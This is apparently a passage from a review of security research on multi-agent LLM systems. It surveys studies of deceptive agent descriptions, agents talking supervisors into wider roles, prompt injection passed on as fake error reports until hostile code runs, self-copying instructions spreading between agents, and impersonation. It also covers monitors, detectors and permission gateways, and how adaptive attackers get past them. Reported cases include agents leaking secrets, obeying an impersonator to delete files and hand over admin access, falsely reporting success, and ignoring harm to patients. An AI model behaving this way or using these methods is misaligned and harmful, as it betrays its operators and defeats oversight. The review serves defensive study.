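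An attack on a multi-agent system may succeed for reasons unrelated to having several agents. Researchers can check by running the same attack on a single agent that does the whole job. Suppose the firm's three agents pay 30 of 100 forged invoices. If a single agent that both reads invoices and makes payments also pays 30, the three-agent system inherited the weakness. If the single agent pays 10, interaction between the agents amplified the weakness, and if it pays none, the interaction created it. This test doesn't work for failures such as collusion, which require more than one agent. For those, researchers have to keep the group and change something inside it, such as which agents can communicate.

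### Descriptions that steer the planner

In many systems, a planner agent divides each job into parts and picks a worker agent for each part by reading the workers' descriptions. The supplier of an outside worker provides its description. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested what a supplier could achieve by changing only that text.

The researchers built a planner and seven workers on AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for multi-agent systems, and ran them on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that involve web pages, documents and other files. Every agent used the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers altered only the database worker's description, keeping its accurate account of what the worker does and adding sentences meant to influence how the planner organised the work.

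With the original description, the system solved 84.31% of the tasks, which fits 43 out of 51. The most damaging of eight altered versions added text that disparaged the web-browsing worker. The share of plans using that worker fell from 60% to 4%, and the system solved only 19 tasks (37.25%). Another version made the planner split jobs into 6.3 parts on average instead of 2, which more than doubled the running time. The seven other versions each reduced the number of tasks solved by between 5 and 14. Chance could explain some of the smallest drops, though all eight versions lowered the score.

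The database worker didn't need to be given any work for the attack to succeed, although the paper's title suggests an agent that lies its way into a job. In the paper's worked example, it appears in none of the three altered plans. Its supplier gained influence over the planner and, through the planner, over the other workers. The database worker therefore had wide influence but very little authority, and narrowing its permissions would not have helped. The harm in these tests was limited to wrong answers and wasted computing, because Yu and colleagues did not try to make the system leak data or run hostile code.

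Three of the attacks, retested on six planner models including GPT-5, shifted the plans in the intended direction every time. On OWL, a second multi-agent system, the attack on the web-browsing worker cut task success from 68.63% to 46%. The system admitted an outsider's text to the planner without checking whether it described the worker or told the planner what to do. When Yu and colleagues added a filter that kept only statements about the worker's own functions, inputs, outputs and limits, task success under the most damaging attack returned to 84.31%.

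A digital signature on the description would not have stopped this, because the supplier really did write it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) makes the same point about agent cards. Agent cards are the description files in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in 2025 so that agents from different organisations could find and use one another. The paper lists ten ways a card can mislead. Some influence which agent gets chosen, some misrepresent an agent's skills, and others hide hostile text from automated checks.

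Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested whether language models could detect hostile cards, not whether such cards succeed. Nine models each caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of 260 artificial hostile cards. The team also collected 310 real cards from the public internet, 28 of which human reviewers judged suspicious or malicious. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 45.7% of the harmless cards, so a firm using it to screen suppliers' agents would turn away nearly half of the honest ones. GPT-5.5 caught 25 and flagged 5% of the harmless cards.

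### A member that asks for more work

An agent already in the system can try to enlarge its role by persuading the agent in charge. For example, the firm's invoice reader might report that it now also coordinates payments. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated supervisor and nine subagents, each with its own tools for jobs such as messaging, payments or web browsing.

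The researchers collected 188 tasks and identified which agents each one needed by running the tasks without an attack and checking the results by hand. In the main experiment, the malicious subagent could try to persuade the supervisor only once, while doing a task within its role. The researchers then counted how many later tasks outside that role the supervisor gave it a part in. They ran the experiment three times with each of six recent models. The table gives the success rates of four of the six strategies when all the agents used the same model.

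| Model | Bare claim of a wider role | Forged records of past work | Honest agents misled into recommending it | Accomplices refuse work unless it comes through the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 83% | 85% | 87% | 64% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 16% | 99% | 97% | 19% |
| Kimi-K3 | 52% | 69% | 70% | 9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 68% | 74% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 16% | 63% | 43% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1% | 53% | 35% | 1% |

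Forged records worked more than half the time on every model, including those that nearly always ignored an unsupported claim. Persuasion worked better than pressure. GPT-5.6-Sol was among the easiest models to fool, although it was strong in other respects.

A firm that checked only whether tasks were completed could easily miss the attack. With Gemini-3.6-Flash in every role, the system completed 97% of tasks under the three strategies that relied only on the attacker's own messages, compared with 96% without an attack. With GPT-5.6-Sol, completion fell from 98% to 81%, a drop the firm would probably notice.

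The attacker gained authority through delegation. Sometimes the supervisor only consulted it, but often the supervisor handed it the whole task, and the attacker then assigned the work to the right agent and collected the results. It could see information meant for others and direct agents whose tools it lacked. It never gained a new tool, because each subagent could use only those on its own list, but the system had no separate limit on delegation, so the supervisor's judgement was the only protection.

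Instructing the supervisor not to accept other agents' claims of authority helped somewhat. On GPT-5.6-Sol, it cut the success of bare claims from 83% to 26%, but it did little against a subagent that pretended an earlier task was still in progress. An attack can also continue to have an effect after the attempts stop. In one sequence of 100 tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, the attacker made its ninth and last attempt at task 63, but its rate of involvement kept rising and peaked at about 67% near task 80 because the supervisor's memory still contained the false claims.

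### Hostile content that honest agents pass on

An attacker who controls no agent can get honest agents to pass an instruction to an agent with more power. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models. A user asked the system to open a web page or file without knowing it was hostile. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the system ran the attacker's code, which would have given the attacker control of the user's computer.

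The attacker wrote the hostile content to look like an error report. The agent that opened the page or file passed the report to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work. The orchestrator treated it as an ordinary problem and sent the job to an agent that could run code. This is a version of the confused deputy problem, because the attacker's request arrived as a report from a trusted agent. The system did not check where the instruction came from, and by the time it reached the agent that ran the code, nothing in the message marked it as coming from a stranger's web page.

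Triedman and colleagues ran each variant ten times, for a total of 60 runs per combination of orchestrator and model. In the main web test, the reported success rates averaged 45% to 64%, depending on the orchestrator. Simple averages of the separate results for each model run from 48.5% to 76.5% instead, so the reported range is best treated as approximate. The most vulnerable combination ran the hostile code every time.

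Three older prompt injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran hostile code when the user asked for it directly, but did so in 58% to 90% of runs when the request came through a web page. The Gemini models, by contrast, ran hostile code about 40% of the time when asked directly.

Success also depended heavily on how the attack was delivered. When a single web page contained both the false error and the code, the average success rate on AutoGen fell to about 20%. MetaGPT ran the code in 45% of web tests but only 3% of tests with a local file.

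In some runs, an agent recognised the danger but the system went ahead anyway. One coding agent wrote warnings into the hostile code but then reported success, and the orchestrator ordered it to run the code. In another run, the coding agent refused to write the code, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version. It included a note saying not to execute the code, but a third agent executed it.

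These cases suggest that dividing the work made the systems less safe, because one agent's refusal did not stop the others. But the baselines do not include a single agent with all the same tools. Such an agent might have been fooled just as often, so the experiment does not show how much of the systems' vulnerability came from having several agents.

A broader and more recent test, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), tried 14 routes of attack on a six-agent system designed to resemble one in commercial use. Overall, 31.2% of attacks succeeded, and four changes to the system's design together cut that rate to 4.2%. Because the 31.2% figure combines all 14 routes, it does not show that systems have become safer since Triedman and colleagues ran their tests.

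### Instructions that copy themselves

In the previous experiments, the hostile instruction needed to reach only one powerful agent. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied hostile instructions that also tell each agent to pass them on. They arranged agents in a chain, where the first read an email, PDF or web page and the rest refined the result. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 360 pairs of user requests and hostile texts, and compared the self-copying instructions with non-copying ones.

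Lee and Tiwari compared an attack that copies itself with an ordinary version. When every agent could see the full message history, copying raised the success rate by about 14% on GPT-4o and 209% on GPT-3.5 in tests of scams, malware and manipulated content. In tests of data theft, where several agents had to cooperate, copying sometimes made the attack less successful because it gave each agent more to do. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying version succeeded about 20% less often than with the full history, but the ordinary version struggled to get past the second agent. Because Lee and Tiwari varied which messages the agents could see, their experiment is better evidence than most that interaction between agents affects the outcome.

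They also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The infection reached every agent in under five turns in the 10-agent town, and in about eleven turns in the 50-agent town. The spread depended on the agents' memory system, which recalled only three memories at a time and favoured those a model had scored as important. The hostile text scored 10 out of 10 when it also manipulated the scoring model. Without that manipulation, it scored 1.94 and the infection died out after three turns.

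The agents had no reliable way to tell where an instruction originated. Lee and Tiwari tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it, which reduced attack success by only 5%. When they combined the labels with a special symbol marking text from other agents, they stopped every attack they tried. They warn that an attacker who generated texts automatically might still get through. A label only identifies the source of a message, and the model can ignore it.

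Newer work measures the spread more carefully. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers infected one agent by editing a file of standing instructions, let it interact with uninfected agents, and then tested whether those agents could infect others. In one example, about 16% of the agents at the third step became infected. If p is the chance of infection at each contact, an infection tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than

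1/p

others. At 16%, that means at least seven. An infection at that rate would die out inside the firm, which has only three agents, but it could keep growing among agents that exchange messages with dozens of others.

An infection can also persist in saved files after a conversation ends. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a framework that loads certain files into an agent's instructions whenever it starts. If an infected agent persuades another to write the hostile text into one of these files, the second agent will treat it as authoritative in every later session. The agent cannot distinguish its owner's instructions from those of a stranger in a shared channel, and if it resists one request, it may accept a differently worded one later. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the attack across different agent frameworks in commercial use, again through saved files and without anyone clicking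 on anything. In both cases, a stranger's text acquires the owner's authority because the framework does not check who caused a change to its instruction files.

### False names and altered messages

An attacker can also impersonate someone the agent already trusts. According to the review *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), messages between agents typically lack cryptographic authentication, and agents often identify one another from the conversation and from descriptions of their roles. An attacker can imitate both by writing a convincing message.

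*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) tests role spoofing, which makes text from an outside source appear to come from a more trusted one, such as the user. The researchers drew the injected tasks from the same pool as the user's own. These were ordinary tasks, such as adding a meeting to a calendar, so a model would not reject them as harmful without noticing the false source. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The tests covered single agents using tools, but an agent that receives messages from other agents has more sources to confuse.

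A familiar name can be enough to give a hostile message authority. In *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent worked in a simulated office and received a hostile email that appeared to come from a colleague. When the office used people's names, the agent leaked all 40 secrets in the test. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles but kept the hostile request the same, it leaked 19. Matching a name in an email to one seen earlier verifies very little, since the sender can type any name, although the paper calls this behaviour identity verification.

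In a case study in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent knew its owner, it compared the account numbers and refused. When the researcher tried again in a separate channel, the agent accepted the false identity and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and reassign administrator access. The agent had access to a reliable identifier, the account number, but did not use it consistently. This single demonstration gives no success rate, but the researcher gained almost total authority.

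Some tests called impersonation tests measure only how far agents defer to a claim of authority. In *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, the attacker adds a line to a user's request saying that it comes from an administrator or another person in authority. The attacker does not forge an account or steal a credential, so a system could pass the test and still accept a stolen bearer token.

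In other experiments, both agents are genuine and the attacker changes the messages between them. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) calls this an "Agent-in-the-Middle" attack. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) trains a model to alter messages gradually over several rounds, while keeping each one close to the original in wording and meaning. If the firm's invoice reader reported the correct account number, an attacker could replace it before the coordinator saw it.

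Signed messages would expose such a change, as they do in Lamport's Byzantine generals problem, provided the attacker can't obtain the signing key. They would not have stopped the web page attacks of Triedman and colleagues, because the agent that read the pages did send the misleading report itself. A firm that signs its agents' messages therefore still has to track where the information in them came from.

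### What the tests seldom measure

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Twenty-one studied attacks that could also be tried on a single agent, but only six made that comparison with a single agent. In the other 15, the attack might have worked equally well on one agent. Thirty-six works, including some of the same ones, studied attacks with no meaningful single-agent version, and 12 of the 36 changed the relation between the agents to see whether it mattered. Many papers therefore show that a multi-agent system is insecure without showing that interactions between its agents are the cause.

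The attack success rates are also hard to compare, because the thirteen works that calculated one counted different events. Among the experiments described above, Triedman and colleagues counted runs in which hostile code started, Zhang and colleagues counted later tasks that involved the wrong agent, and the role-spoofing study counted completed injected tasks. Role spoofing's success rate of over 95% does not make it more dangerous than an attack that takes over a computer in half of all attempts.

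Twenty of the audited works examined full records of what the agents did, but only one of these stated explicitly which events depended on which. Without that information, it is hard to tell where a check would have stopped the attack. For example, a log may show that one agent read a hostile page and another later ran a program, but not whether the first event caused the second.

Many of the test systems were also artificial. Ten of the 44 works used deception games or negotiations, and many others used invented tasks with fixed roles. The results show that an attack is possible under the tested conditions, but they provide little basis for estimating how often it would succeed against a particular company. The percentages from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are especially poor guides to current systems because those models are several generations old. Newer models are still vulnerable, however.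 GPT-5.6-Sol accepted an unsupported claim of a wider role in 83% of the tasks where Zhang and colleagues tested it.

The largest gap concerns how agents join and leave a system. In 42 of the 44 works, the researchers fixed the set of agents before the test began. The other two let agents start new ones to a limited extent, under a single administrator. Most tests therefore begin after somebody has decided which agents to admit and trust, so they provide little evidence about how a stranger's agent gets in or what happens when an organisation tries to remove one. Yang and colleagues also found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention. If the firm discovered that its invoice reader had been compromised for a month, these experiments would offer little help in finding every saved note, credential and instruction the agent had left behind.

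## Experiments on groups with a bad member

A forged invoice can subvert the firm's invoice-reading agent, but the harm depends on what the other agents do with its reports. Researchers test this by planting a faulty agent in a group of agents and measuring how much the group's results worsen. Most planted agents only make mistakes, so these experiments are better evidence about malfunction than about an attacker with a goal.

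### The layout of the group

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems of two to five agents, so between a fifth and a half of each system's agents were faulty. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it kept its role but made errors that were hard to notice. In others they altered its outgoing messages, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines in each one. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

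The systems had three layouts. In a linear system each agent passes its work to the next, in a flat one the agents talk as equals, and in a hierarchical one an agent at the top directs or judges the others. On a 100-point scale, average scores fell by 5.5 points in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones. The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of causing errors. How much better the hierarchical systems did is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives their drops as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which cannot average 5.5.

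The task mattered about as much as the layout. Performance fell by 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in arithmetic puzzles, 5.4 in comparing two texts and 4.7 in translation. One wrong line can break a program, while a translation with one clumsy sentence can still score well. Paying invoices is closer to programming, since one wrong digit in an account number can send the money to the wrong account.

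Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchy's resilience to a top agent that sees several answers to the same problem. If they are right, a hierarchy without this redundancy should do badly. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports such a result from experiments that introduced faults into messages while keeping the task and the model the same across layouts. The flat layout still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential layout and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. In the sequential and hierarchical layouts, the evidence had only one route to the agents that needed it, while the flat layout had a second, direct route. The firm's coordinator is at the top of a hierarchy, but it learns about each invoice only from the invoice reader, so the firm's system resembles the hierarchy that did badly.

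The second route mostly prevented failures that the system would have detected anyway. In a matched set of runs, about 95% failed under the sequential and hierarchical layouts and 32.1% under the flat one. Silent failures, which nothing in the system detected, made up 18% to 19% of the failures in the first two layouts and 51.6% in the flat one, so all three had about 17 silent failures per 100 runs.

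In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) planted a prejudice rather than an error. Five copies of one model judged 1,000 people from each of three datasets, deciding, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers replaced one or more replies with a fixed answer, yes for men and no for women, and a sexist justification. They then counted how many later decisions differed from those in an undisturbed run.

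With Qwen3-8B, the model that most readily adopted the prejudice, a biased reply from the first agent in a chain changed about 25% of the next agent's decisions. When every agent could see every other agent's replies, few decisions changed until four of the five replies were biased, and then only 12% did. In a star, where one central agent talks to all the others, a biased reply from the central agent changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions. One to three biased replies from the outer agents changed almost no decisions. Some agents explicitly rejected reasoning from gender but still reversed their decisions by reinterpreting the same facts about education or income.

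The densely connected groups also decided by majority vote, while the chain and the star left the decision to one agent, so voting may explain part of the densely connected groups' advantage. Each planted reply appeared only once, and the agent behaved normally afterwards, so a hijacked agent that repeats its claim could do more damage.

The faulty agent's position also affected performance in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. A five-agent software team scored 26.8 on programming when its coder was faulty and 22.0 when the faulty agent was the product manager, which tells the others what to build.

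These rankings do not hold for every threat. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, studied groups of honest agents with a malicious user. The star was the worst layout for browser tasks, completing 31% of harmful requests compared with 10% for a single agent, but the chain was worst for programming, at 42.5%. Splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking steps made each agent less likely to refuse its part.

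### Why teammates miss problems

A group might protect itself by having its members check one another. Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge what it received, and added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In a three-agent linear system, a faulty coder cut programming accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%. Using both measures together raised it to 75.0%.

Checking works less well when nobody is responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. None of the agents was hostile or deliberately faulty. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000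 per patient. It could not do both, because meeting the 95% target meant catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In a second task, recommending news articles, a limit on misinformation conflicted with a target for views.

The table shows how many points the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's. For sepsis, the score is the percentage of cases caught. For news, it is the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

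| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A firm therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the agent alone, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

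Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents did. Coders kept to their own modules, and some that saw the harm ignored it or explained it away. Across all five models, the single agent's lead shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9 after the researchers adjusted for the three recorded behaviours. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so this strong association doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the lead.

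The best remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. On sepsis, the safety lead alone raised the team's score by 26.4 points, the specification alone by 15.2, and the two together by 31.8. On news, the safety lead alone raised it by only 1.5 points and the two together by 8.5. Peer review did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

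This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' success in telling every agent to challenge the others, but their faulty code was in the messages the other agents were reading. The sepsis program's failure showed up only when somebody ran the assembled program. A safety lead also adds a risk, because it can change every file and an attacker would therefore gain more by hijacking it than by hijacking any other coder.

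### Watching one agent for signs of failure

Software outside the group can also watch the agents. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) built a monitor that looks for confusion. They call an agent "rogue" if its errors could harm the group's performance, with or without an attacker.

They tested it mainly on a detective game. In one version, one agent knows what the culprit looks like, another knows what all the suspects look like, and they have to identify the culprit by exchanging questions and answers. A wrong accusation ends the game, so the monitor has to act before an agent makes one.

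A language model chooses each word from a list of candidates with probabilities. When an agent writes a suspect's number, the monitor reads these probabilities and calculates their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which measures how undecided the model is. Entropy is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one suspect, and about 3.3 if it divides it evenly among ten. A simple classifier, trained on earlier games that ended in success or failure, combines entropy with two related measures and the number of turns so far to estimate the chance of success. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the software wipes the shared conversation and the agents start again.

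With Qwen-2.5-72B, the agents won 59.8% of games without the monitor, 70.1% with one restart allowed and 72.2% with two. The largest gain in any version of the game was 17.4 points, with Llama-3.1-70B. The restarts made the detective games 1.4 to 1.9 times as long. In a simulation where agents share a fishing ground, the fish stock survived in 35% of Qwen-1.5-110B runs without the monitor and 55% with it, though with only 20 runs this could be chance.

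Barbi and colleagues reviewed 50 alarms and found a real problem behind 76% of them, most often that an agent had shared false information. The other 24% were false alarms, in which they could find nothing wrong. These figures don't measure how often healthy games set off an alarm or how many failures the monitor missed.

The method probably works better on confused agents than on hostile ones. A hijacked invoice reader that has accepted the attacker's account number as correct may report it with complete confidence. The monitor also needs past failures to learn from. Restarting a conversation does not reverse a payment that has already been made.

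### Finding a suspect from the pattern of messages

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks at the whole group instead. After each round of conversation, the software draws a graph with a point for each agent and a line between any two that can communicate. It converts each agent's output and the messages sent along each line into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A neural network designed for graphs updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that send it messages, and estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. The software then blocks all messages from the suspected agents, but they can still receive messages.

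The researchers trained the network on conversations in which they knew who the attackers were. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 agents connected in a star answered common-sense questions while attackers among them argued for wrong answers. The share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers was 24.7% at the start. After three rounds, it was 74.4% without the defence and 29.1% with it. A network trained on groups of eight also worked on larger ones, cutting the share of misled agents in a group of 65 from 50.8% to 11.5%.

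It did worse against attacks delivered through the agents' tools. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the defended groups ended up with more misled agents than the undefended ones in all four layouts.

Without the defence, the DeepSeek agents in the star were misled more often than those in a chain (55.2%). In Chataigner and colleagues' study, by contrast, dense connections protected the groups. The difference may be due to the attacker's persistence, because a majority can outvote one biased reply, but an attacker that keeps arguing can use each extra connection to persuade another agent.

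G-Safeguard's accuracy in identifying attackers was mostly above 75%, and above 80% in groups whose agents had different roles. These figures are hard to interpret because accuracy can count both the attackers caught and the honest agents correctly left unflagged. In a group of eight with one attacker, software that never flagged any agent would be 87.5% accurate. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that by the time their method finds an attacker, it has already misled some other agents.

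Later designs address some of these limits. *BlindGuard* (2025) learns what normal agents look like, so it does not need examples of known attackers, which few firms have. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) takes the same approach and reports an AUC above 90% in every setting, although G-Safeguard still gave the best defence overall. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacker a higher score than a randomly chosen honest agent. It does not measure how many honest agents a firm would cut off at its chosen threshold. *SAIGuard* (2026) is designed to act before harmful messages spread, by simulating the state of the group's communication.

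Normal behaviour also changes, for instance when a firm adds an agent with a new job. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) therefore updates its model of normal behaviour slowly and its model of attacks quickly, so that an attacker can't easily get hostile behaviour accepted as normal.

### When bad agents are rare

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, of which 5 are bad. Its detector catches 95% of bad agents and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. It will raise about 5 true alarms (0.95 × 5 = 4.75) and about 20 false ones (0.02 × 995 = 19.9). An agent that sets off the alarm is therefore bad only about 19% of the time. In general, if b is the share of agents that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

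db / (db + f(1 − b)).

The same detector would look much better in laboratory tests on groups of eight with one attacker each, where 87% of its alarms would be true. Failures were also common in Barbi and colleagues' detective game, which helps explain how 76% of the alarms they reviewed could be true.

Repeated checks increase the number of good agents wrongly flagged. If the detector runs after each of ten rounds and its false alarms are independent, it will flag about 18% of the good agents at least once, or roughly 180 of them. In practice the same few agents would probably trigger false alarms repeatedly, so the number would be lower.

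Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last 5% of bad agents. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the company would get about 4 false alarms and 5 true ones. If it instead kept the original error rates and ran a second, independent check on every flagged agent, it would be left with about 4.5 true alarms and fewer than one false one. But a second language model that reads the same messages is unlikely to be independent, because models tend to make the same errors.

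The company also has to decide what an alarm should do. If it automatically cuts off a payments agent, suppliers don't get paid when the alarm is false. A person could review all 25 alarms instead, unless the detector runs every few minutes.

### Attackers who adapt

Detectors catch fewer attacks if attackers can learn what triggers an alert. The evidence for this comes mainly from defences that protect single agents or models, so it only suggests what a hostile member of a group could do.

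*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Almost no attacks had succeeded in the original reported results for many of these defences. When attackers adapted to each defence, more than 90% of their attacks succeeded against most of them. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), adaptive jailbreaks succeeded about half the time against an undefended agent, and still succeeded 35% to 40% of the time against two defences that did not change.

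*CAITLYN* (2026) shows that updating a defence to catch new attacks can also increase false alarms. An attacker started with 113 injection attacks that the paper's system had blocked and could rewrite each one up to five times, learning after each attempt only whether it had got through. The attacker succeeded with 38 of them (33.6%). One update to the defence then caught all 38, but the false-alarm rate on harmless text rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. If the rate for agents rose by as much, the company with 1,000 agents would go from 4 false alarms to 20.

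Traps may work better against attackers who know about them, because the attacker still has to stop the hijacked agent from triggering one. *AgentShield* (2026) gives an agent fake tools that it has no legitimate reason to use. In 1,728 runs, some with attackers who knew every detail of the defence, no attack on a commercial model escaped detection, but seven on open-source models did. The commercial result rests on only 43 successful attacks, all on GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-5-mini refused every attack. Even when the attack text warned that a tool was a trap, agents called the fake tools 87 times in total across all the models.

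### Removing the agent and what it left behind

G-Safeguard responds to an alarm by blocking the suspect agent's messages to other agents. This limits the spread of false information but leaves the suspect's own powers intact. If the firm only blocked the payments agent's outgoing messages, the agent could still send money because the bank would still accept its token. The firm also has to revoke the agent's credentials and any authority it has passed to other agents.

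A bad agent can also keep affecting the group after it has been reset. When Barbi and colleagues reset only the agent that had triggered the alarm and kept the shared conversation, the group won 56.6% of its games, no better than the 59.8% it won without intervention. The improvement came from wiping the conversation. Their agents were confused rather than hostile, but a falsehood planted by a hostile agent would remain in the conversation in the same way.

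Long-term memory is harder to clean than a conversation. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, describes shared memory as a high-risk surface because an attacker can plant text there and use it to steal data or take control much later. It adds that the damage is much harder to undo than in a single-agent system. Other agents may have summarised the planted text, built plans on it or saved it again in their own words. Yang and colleagues argue that how a system stores information determines whether anyone can trace and repair what agents derived from a bad entry.

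If the firm's invoice reader was compromised for a month, the coordinator may have saved an attacker's bank account as a supplier's new details. The entry would carry the coordinator's name, so a search for everything the invoice reader wrote would miss it. To find it, the firm needs a record of which reports the coordinator relied on for each entry it saved. Without that record, the firm can either restore the memory from before the compromise and lose a month of genuine changes, or recheck every supplier's details by hand.

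## Tests of permission systems outside the model

Monitoring and clean-up deal with an agent after it has gone wrong. A permission system limits the damage in advance, but only if the model cannot influence what the system permits. Suppose the firm's payments agent holds a token for the whole bank account and has an instruction to pay only approved invoices. If a forged invoice takes over the model, the instruction no longer restrains the agent, but the token still gives it access to the whole account.

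Dantuluri and Sundi turn this into a standard for judging designs. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the agent can still exceed its delegated authority. A defence that relies on a second model can fail this test too. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, attacked IsolateGPT, a defence in which one model plans the work and the system flags tool calls outside the plan. When hostile text from a poisoned document store reached the planning model, 43% to 55% of the attacks succeeded.

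### How an enforcement point works

An enforcement point is ordinary software between an agent and its tools. When the model proposes an action, the software checks it against fixed rules and either forwards or refuses it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that this check belongs at each tool call, because no one issuing a credential at the start of a session can know what the agent will later try to do with it.

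Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe such a system in detail. When an agent asks to send money, it also states a purpose, such as paying a bill. A policy engine then checks that:

1. nobody has suspended the agent;
2. the tool is on the approved list;
3. sensitive values, such as the payee, come from an acceptable source;
4. the policy allows the stated purpose for this tool;
5. the agent's trust score, which falls after suspicious behaviour, is high enough;
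6. the agent already holds any permissions this one depends on;
7. the new permission would not complete a forbidden combination.

If the request passes every check, the engine signs a token. In the sample banking policy, the token allows one payment and expires after 30 seconds. A gateway verifies the token before passing the request to the bank's software.

The stated purpose is weak evidence of what an agent is doing, because the model supplies it and a hijacked agent can falsely claim to be paying a bill. Suresh and Gao acknowledge this and use the purpose only to stop an agent from reusing a token for something else.

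The arrangement also works only if the agent has no other route to the bank. If the payments agent still has its old bank token, it can bypass the gateway. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, describes a remedy in which a vault keeps the real credentials and gives agents only references to them.

### The rules it can apply

A role-based system gives permissions to a role, such as "payments agent", and every agent in that role has them for every task. An attribute-based system checks properties of the agent, the action, the object and the circumstances, such as the amount of a payment and the time of day. Under mandatory access control, an administrator labels agents and data, and the agents can't change the labels or the rules that use them. A capability system requires a token for the particular action.

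The table shows how the firm might use each kind of rule and what would happen to a forged invoice with a thief's account number on it.

| Kind of rule | Example in the firm | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | Agents in the payments role may send payments | Paid |
| Attribute-based | Payments under £10,000 may go to approved accounts during office hours | Refused, unless the thief's account is on the list |
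| Mandatory | Information from outside the firm may not lead to a payment | Refused, along with every honest invoice |
| Capability-based | This token allows one payment to one account | Depends on where the account number in the token came from |

Real systems mix these. Ji and colleagues write mandatory rules about attributes, while Suresh and Gao check attributes before issuing a capability.

Most of these ideas are older than language models. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes Telescript, a system from General Magic in which small programs, called agents, travelled between computers to shop or book tickets for their owners. Each agent had a permit that it could read but not enlarge. The agent's owner, the place it was visiting and the operator of that part of the network could each set limits, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. Telescript blocked an agent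 that tried a forbidden action and destroyed one that used more than its allowance of time, size or computation.

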